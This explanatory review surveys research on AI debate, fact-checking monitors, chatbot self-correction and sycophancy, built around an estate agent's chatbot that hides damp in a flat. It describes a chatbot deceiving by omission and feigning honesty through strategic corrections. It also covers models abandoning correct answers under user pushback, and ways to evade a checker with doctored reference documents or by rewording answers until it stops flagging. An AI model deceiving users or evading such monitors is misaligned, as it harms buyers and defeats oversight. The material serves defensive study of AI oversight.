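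Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, provided the best-known early test of debate. The questions were about science fiction stories of several thousand words, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. For each question, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. They wrote their arguments at the same time in each of three rounds, and could see the arguments from earlier rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

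For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. These are the percentages of correct decisions, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and adviser:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and choosing the one a model judge was most likely to accept. Model judges made more correct decisions when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but fewer when a lone adviser was more persuasive. Training a chatbot to persuade therefore does more harm if no opponent argues against it.

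The conditions suited debate well. The story contained enough information to settle every question, and judges could rely on the marked quotations. The researchers also selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 after training and testing.

### Debates about what people already believe

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) extended debate to a subject on which people have their own opinions. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged claims about the disease. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both citing sources, and the judge could question either. In other sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen position.

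Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser left it roughly where it was, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. That average hides what matters most to the buyer, because it combines truthful advisers with untruthful ones. Separating them, using the detailed results that Rahman and colleagues report, gives a different picture:

| Who argued | Correct judgments afterwards |
|---|---|
| One adviser, for the true position | 84% |
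| One adviser, for the false position | 37% |
| Two debaters | 70% |

All three groups of sessions began with 61 to 63% of judgments correct. An adviser arguing for the false position talked people out of about half their correct answers. Adding an opponent prevented most of that damage, but people judged more accurately with a truthful adviser alone than with a debate. On these figures, a single adviser has to be truthful about 70% of the time to match a debate. An opposing system is therefore most useful when there is good reason to distrust the speaker, and it lowers accuracy when the speaker is nearly always right.

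Sceptical judges gained 7 points from debate, about as much as the others did. But they also gained 5 points from the single adviser, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, gives weaker support than its title suggests. Participants judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Among those who each read one finished debate, in which both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It hardly changed among those who questioned a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

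The rise after debate was statistically significant, but this group had started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, too few to show reliably that its final accuracy of 57.6% was better than guessing or than the other group's 48.8%. Confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy in sessions where people judged after reading a debate. About 61% of all these judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of 75 or higher out of 100.

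The lower accuracy may have arisen because Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no document that the judge lacked and no way to prove a quotation. Their review of earlier work supports this explanation, since debate has helped more consistently when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The assumption that lying is harder also seems to depend on what the judge knows. Jones and colleagues found that models arguing alone were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people had little confidence in their own answers, so an opponent has to supply the knowledge such listeners lack.

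### When the judge is another model

Debate is less dependable when the judge is an AI model, such as an agent that a buyer sends to deal with an estate agent's chatbot. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but a small Gemma model's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Models that already answer most questions correctly have little to gain from a debate and can still be talked into mistakes.

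*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps a model judge if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the argument. A critic with the survey would easily meet the first condition, but the second depends on whether the buyer's agent checks the argument.

Adding more models to the discussion doesn't solve the problem. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of models that debated a question after one or more members had been misinformed. With one misinformed member, debate was never significantly better than having the models vote separately, and on ethical questions it was worse. The misinformed model persuaded others, which it couldn't have done if they had voted separately. Debate did better than voting only when most of the group had been misinformed, because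 a vote then confirms the majority's error.

### How a debater differs from a fact-checker

A fact-checker reaches a verdict by examining the evidence, and may conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, whereas a debater argues for a verdict chosen in advance. If the estate agent's chatbot truthfully tells a buyer that the boiler is new, a fact-checker confirms it or stays silent, but a debater assigned to oppose the chatbot has to argue that the boiler is old. The buyer then has to judge who is right, which is more work than reading a fact-checker's verdict.

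However, an opponent can challenge misleading truths that a checker of individual claims would pass. In response to the answer about the repainted bedroom, it can ask why only that bedroom needed paint and quote the survey's page on damp. None of these experiments tested misleading truths separately, but an opponent seems better suited to handling them than a checker that only lists verdicts.

As *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out, a debater arguing for a false answer also isn't necessarily lying. If it sincerely believes the answer, it may argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the right one, which undermines the assumption that lies are harder to defend. In the case of the doctored survey, two models with different versions could each argue sincerely, and the buyer would have to find out which version was genuine.

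Even a debate that reaches the right answer can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that checking every statement for accuracy doesn't control how debaters frame true evidence. For example, a debate might correctly establish that the survey found damp, but leave the buyer expecting ruinous repairs and misjudging what the damp means for the price, because the opponent quoted only the worst cases.

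Some systems combine the two roles by holding the debate out of sight and giving people the result. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, built one called ED2D, in which two teams of model agents argue that a claim is true or false while a program retrieves evidence from Wikipedia. A panel of models picks the winner. The researchers tested it on 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged:

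| Method, all using GPT-4o | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One model, no evidence | 60.0% |
| One model with evidence | 69.4% |
| Simple debate, no evidence | 68.5% |
| Simple debate with evidence | 70.7% |
| ED2D | 77.9% |

Once a model had the evidence, a simple debate added only about one point. ED2D's longer debate, with larger teams and a scoring panel, added another seven. Evidence and argument each seem to help a good deal alone, but less when the other is already there. When ED2D was right, its written debates were about as effective at changing people's beliefs as articles by professional fact-checkers. But it got 99 of the 448 claims wrong, and its debates could also be persuasive when it was wrong.

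Time is another obstacle to debate in a live conversation. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, which is too long for a buyer to spend on every claim the chatbot makes. A practical version might work like an ordinary fact-checker most of the time and argue only when the evidence contradicts the chatbot on something expensive.

### A chatbot that takes back its own statement

The agent that made a false claim could also correct it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a scripted false statement, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated their belief in the statement from 1 to 7, then continued the small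 talk.

Then came the correction. Drew delivered it to a third of the participants, a chatbot called Dr. Kerry delivered it to another third, and the rest read it on a web page. These are the results:

| Who made the correction | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The differences in belief are small enough to be due to chance, but people trusted Drew more and rated its expertise higher after it had corrected itself. Several took the correction as a sign of honesty, or as evidence that Drew could learn.

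Every participant in the experiment received a correction, so it can't show how much belief would have fallen if people had just rated the statement twice. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility, but they measured trust only at the end, so Drew may have lost some trust by admitting the error, though less than when someone else pointed it out. The published statistics imply that the main comparisons used 102 of the 120 participants.

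People who said they had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction, but not when Dr. Kerry or the web page did. The correlation is modest and comes from a group of about 33 people, but it suggests that a chatbot people feel close to may be well placed to correct its own mistakes, and presumably also to mislead them.

These results favour letting an honest chatbot correct its own errors. A checker that finds an error could pass the evidence to the chatbot, which would then tell the buyer. The buyer would learn the truth and continue to trust the chatbot, which deserves that trust.

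The same arrangement would be a mistake with a chatbot that is trying to deceive. Drew made one scripted error, had nothing to gain from it, and withdrew it without argument. The estate agent's chatbot has no reason to withdraw its claim that the flat is dry unless someone forces it to, and it could then appear honest by admitting what the checker had already found. It could also volunteer corrections about the council tax to make its answer about the damp more believable. One of the people Dr. Kerry corrected decided that Drew had been friendly only to hide its lies. That was unfair to Drew, but a buyer who thought the same of the estate agent's chatbot would be right, and would have reason to check its other answers before making an offer.

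## When the checker is wrong or serves someone else

A buyer who stops trusting the estate agent's chatbot will rely more on the checker, so the checker's faults do more harm. It may misjudge a claim, be swayed by the chatbot's arguments or accept a false document as genuine. It may also belong to someone who wants the flat sold.

### Wrong and unsure verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how a fallible AI fact-checker affects people's judgement. They showed 2,159 American adults 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Other groups also saw fact-checks written either by people or by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model. ChatGPT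 gave these verdicts:

| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, but they clearly did harm in two cases. People were 13 points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false, and 9 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had labeled uncertain.

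The second effect comes from only two headlines, so it may be peculiar to them. Still, it should worry anyone designing a checker that abstains when it lacks evidence. ChatGPT's unsure replies often began by conceding that the story was possible, and readers may have taken this as mild support. A checker without the survey would probably be safer telling the buyer that it has no information about damp, and suggesting they ask for the survey, than saying that the bedroom could well be dry but it can't confirm this.

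ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 headlines as false, but this did not reliably help readers. The human fact-checks also hardly changed belief in false headlines. They helped mostly by leading people to believe more of the true ones, and ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines. A checker that only flags falsehoods may therefore help much less than one that also confirms true claims.

### What newer fact-checkers do

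How much newer models have improved depends on the evidence available to them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that a model matched PolitiFact's label on every claim. Standard models that relied on memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning before answering hardly helped, and web search helped moderately. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

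The last score is less impressive than it looks because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the database contained the article about the claim being checked. The model mainly had to find that article and copy its label. The low scores make the models look worse than they are, because a model that rates a "mostly true" claim as "half true" gets no credit.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree too. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes research on Grok, a chatbot that users of the social network X can ask to check a post. Users sent Grok and a rival, Perplexity, about 1.56 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. On a sample of 188 posts, Grok 3's verdicts matched a professional's 57.9% of the time, and the professionals' verdicts matched each other's 59.3% of the time. On disputed posts, an AI checker may therefore be about as good as a comparison with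 professionals can show, though two surveyors examining the same bedroom wall should agree more often than the fact-checkers did.

Claims about breaking news are harder to check. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked mistook an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real photograph. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often by citing Full Fact's articles. A live checker has to give its verdict before such articles exist, and for a private matter like the buyer's back bedroom, they will probably never exist.

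People also follow a modern checker when it is wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports experiments in which 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Its correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction, unlike ChatGPT 3.5's, perhaps because it had better evidence and participants could ask it as many questions as they liked. But trust also changed significantly when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive. Gupta and colleagues saw similar over-reliance on wrong alerts from their smartwatch. When a speaker is mostly honest, most alerts can be wrong even if the checker is fairly accurate.

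### A checker that changes its mind

A checker can also reach the right verdict and then abandon it. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the person they are talking to even when that person is wrong.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations containing repeated false statements. According to University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026), GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more likely to accept false statements on obscure topics, which could make a checker less reliable on claims about one flat. Some alternately accepted and rejected the same statement, so whether a buyer received a warning could depend on when the checker judged the claim. But four models corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

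The study's ranking of DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest model to persuade is doubtful. It ranked there mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its answers. All seven models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier.

Some of these models may not have known the truth. A test called HAUNT separates ignorance from giving in. A model first generates true and false statements about a film or book, then judges them in a separate conversation. After that, the researchers present the false ones as true, for instance by saying they love a scene that doesn't exist. They write in Stuff that models sometimes accept a statement they had earlier identified as false. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) reports that the five models tested, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, varied widely in how well they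 resisted false claims.

In a newer test, which UNESCO and University College London reported in November 2026, researchers challenged 15 models on climate science questions they had answered correctly. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), about eight in ten of these changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

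The report's lead author told UN News that a model can reverse its answer in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, but that figure covers only answers that changed at some point. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points overall. The models therefore seem to have given up roughly a quarter of their correct answers at the first objection and roughly a third in total.

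Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report also gives no results for individual models in this test. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with current chatbots, and none gave way at the first objection. Claude and Gemini held firm throughout. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. Illingworth's test is tiny, but it suggests that a checker's resistance to pressure depends heavily on which model it uses.

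Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how the objection is worded. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed short exchanges with 11 leading models about 760,000 times, with and without a user objection. The main questions were moral, so they measured changes of verdict rather than errors. When the user fairly confidently asserted the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini changed its own 38 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, so which of these two models seems easier to sway depends on the objection used. Neither objection changed Claude Opus 5's verdicts.

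A checker also needs to be able to change its verdict, because the chatbot may have a genuine newer survey. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would not distinguish the two. They also found that models changed their verdicts far more often on questions they had answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. A checker is therefore probably easiest to sway when it is already unsure, which is also when a buyer needs it most.

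### Keeping the speaker's arguments at a distance

In all these tests, the pressure came from the model's own user. The estate agent's chatbot would be talking to the buyer while the checker read along, which may help the checker resist such pressure. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed models their own answer to a question and a conflicting one. The models were more likely to adopt the conflicting answer when it came as a user's reply than when they compared the two side by side. Detailed reasoning made a reply more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections were more persuasive than formal critiques.

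A checker should treat the chatbot's reply as a document to assess alongside the evidence, not as a message to answer. It could also judge each claim in a fresh session, so that the chatbot can't gradually persuade it over many turns. Ordinary code could prevent the checker from withdrawing a warning unless it has received new evidence. If the chatbot replied that a survey the checker had relied on was out of date, the warning would stay until the checker had seen a newer survey.

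Designers could go further and show the checker only the extracted claims, without any of the chatbot's arguments. But then it couldn't detect that the answer about the repainted bedroom avoids the buyer's question. Comparing a claim with evidence is also difficult. In the UNESCO tests, where no one argued with the systems, even the strongest ones correctly judged whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim only 71 to 77% of the time.

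### When the reference document is false

A checker that is not persuaded by the chatbot may still defer to a false document. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reference answer affects a checker's reading of an argument. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Eight models, including one of the three, then checked the solutions for errors. Without a reference answer, the checkers' balanced accuracy averaged 64%, where guessing would score 50%. When the prompt included the correct answer, labeled as known to be correct, the average rose to 80%.

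The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers. For 82 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, they presented that same wrong answer as the correct one. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than they had with the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor working without a reference had identified the step where the solution first went wrong. The monitors passed 98 of these as free of errors when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true answer.

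A false reference can also produce false alarms. The researchers paired 50 sound solutions with wrong reference answers that contradicted them. The flag rate rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new cases the monitor blamed a particular step that was sound. A buyer who received such a warning would see a specific and plausible explanation of an error that didn't exist.

Stronger models were no safer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when given no reference, but only 19% when given the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%. The monitors reasonably relied on an answer that the prompt presented as correct, but an estate agent could exploit the same trust with a doctored survey. If the buyer mentioned a musty smell and the chatbot replied evasively, a checker that might otherwise become suspicious might dismiss these signs because of the survey.

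One possible defence is to run the check twice, with and without the document, and tell the buyer if the verdicts conflict. Yeadon and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for testing monitors, but didn't test whether it protects users. A reference can also be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Similarly, an old survey could record damp that the seller has since treated, and the checker would flag a true claim.

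### Who owns the checker

The estate agent could offer its own checker, which might correct mistakes about council tax but never mention damp. The company that developed the chatbot's model has less interest in this sale, but the estate agent is its customer, and every flag makes its model look worse.

Even an owner with no stake in the sale can change the checker after people come to rely on it. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok's third version promoted fringe views on climate change in a way that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked about the shift, Grok replied that its developer, xAI, had taken steps to make it "politically neutral". A chatbot's account of its own development is weak evidence of why its answers changed, but they did change, and the people who used Grok to check facts had no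 say in it.

People don't reliably discount a slanted checker. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers built one chatbot that searched only left-leaning news outlets and another that searched only right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect the corresponding ideology. Both chatbots changed how much participants trusted headlines, including participants with the opposite ideology. The researchers had shown participants examples of each chatbot's sources but hadn't told them outright that the chatbots were partisan.

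Calling a checker biased may make its corrections less effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT on people with misconceptions about economics and found that it corrected them less effectively when they thought it was politically biased. A deceptive chatbot could exploit this by telling a home buyer that the checker works for a rival estate agent.

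A checker with a different owner may still make the same mistakes as the chatbot if both models learned from the same sources. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 claims in 100 wrong. A checker that misses 20% of false claims leaves two of them unflagged, while one that shares most of the chatbot's misconceptions and misses 70% leaves seven. *Generative AI and health misinformation* raises the general concern that AI corrections rely on the same systems that can generate misinformation. It is unclear how much the errors of real chatbots and checkers overlap.

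Shared training should matter most for general knowledge, such as whether a remedy works. It matters less for the flat, because the answer depends on the survey and neither model learned about the bedroom in training. Sharing a developer could still cause problems there, because a model may judge models from its own family more leniently, as two of the three judges may have done in Fogliato and colleagues' audit.

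### Privacy and the case for a local checker

A checker that watches for misleading answers has to read the whole conversation. With the flat, that could include the buyer's maximum budget and the reason they need to move quickly, both of which would be useful to an estate agent. Other conversations are more sensitive. *AI Watchdog* cites a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a twenty-minute conversation. A checker would help people most in conversations like these, where it would also be most harmful for a second company to store a copy.

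*AI Watchdog* therefore keeps the checker separate from the chatbot and uses a model with open weights, which anyone can download. The system is a prototype, but the paper describes this design as a step towards running the checker on the user's own device. A local checker needn't send the conversation to another company, and its developer can't change it unless the user installs an update. Outsiders can also test the exact model the user runs.

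The main drawback of running the checker on a home computer is lower accuracy, since a home computer can't run the largest models. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors included Qwen3-32B, an open model that a powerful home computer can run in compressed form. Without a reference answer, its balanced accuracy was 53%, hardly better than guessing, compared with 84% for Claude Fable 5. With the true answer in the prompt, it flagged 96% of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and Fable 5 flagged 99%. These last two figures don't count false alarms, which were frequent when Qwen worked without a reference. Even so, a small local checker with a genuine survey could probably catch most claims that directly contradict it, though without the survey it would probably judge the chatbot's arguments poorly.

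Running the model locally doesn't keep everything private. If the checker searches the web for a survey of 12 Mill Lane, the search company learns which flat the buyer is considering. Open weights also help the estate agent, who can download the same model and reword the chatbot's answers until the checker stops flagging them. Someone also has to maintain the checker, although the buyers it protects may use it only once every ten years.

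As a compromise, the checker could run routine checks locally and ask the buyer before sending a single difficult claim to a larger model. The larger model would receive the claim about damp but not the buyer's budget. Without the rest of the conversation, it would be better at catching false claims than misleading truths.

### A warning is also persuasion

Even an independent checker tries to change what the buyer believes. The methods that make its corrections effective can also help a deceiver, as Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy theories showed. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* quotes researchers who warn that powerful actors with access to the best training techniques could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. They add that people with limited computing resources might be able to train highly persuasive systems too.

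A rival estate agent, for example, could give away a checker that points out every fault in other agents' flats and none in the rival's own. Each warning might be true and come with a page reference, but together they would steer buyers towards the rival. Checking each warning separately wouldn't reveal this, just as checking each of the chatbot's claims doesn't reveal that it left out the damp.

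The checker therefore needs to meet the standards it applies to the speaker. It should show its evidence, disclose who pays for it and make clear which claims it hasn't checked. It should confirm true favourable claims as readily as it disputes false ones. Testers can look for a hidden slant by giving it matching conversations about flats from different agents. They should also measure how well buyers tell true claims from false ones, in case the checker merely puts them off every flat.

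### What the EU's ban covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It covers a system only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms).

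Suppose the flat is in Dublin. An estate agent who instructs a chatbot to deny known damp is using a deceptive technique, and a buyer who pays the full price as a result has made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act sets no monetary threshold for significant harm, so it is less clear whether a repair bill of a few thousand euros qualifies.

A chatbot that learned to mislead from training on sales is a harder case. The ban covers effects as well as aims, and under the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, the company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" makes it arguable whether the ban covers a habit that nobody designed. The ban probably doesn't cover honest errors or, in most cases, guesses. It also doesn't cover a conversation that leaves someone believing a conspiracy theory but leads to no harmful decision. A checker that deceives its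 users can breach the ban just as a chatbot can, but the ban doesn't require anyone to provide a checker.

The recitals also protect common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, so the ban may not cover the answer about the repainted bedroom. The buyer may have a stronger case under the EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids traders to mislead consumers by omission, whether or not they use AI. The buyer will probably discover the damp only after the sale, and under either law will then need evidence of what the chatbot told them. The checker's record of the conversation could provide that evidence, unless the buyer has deleted it for privacy.
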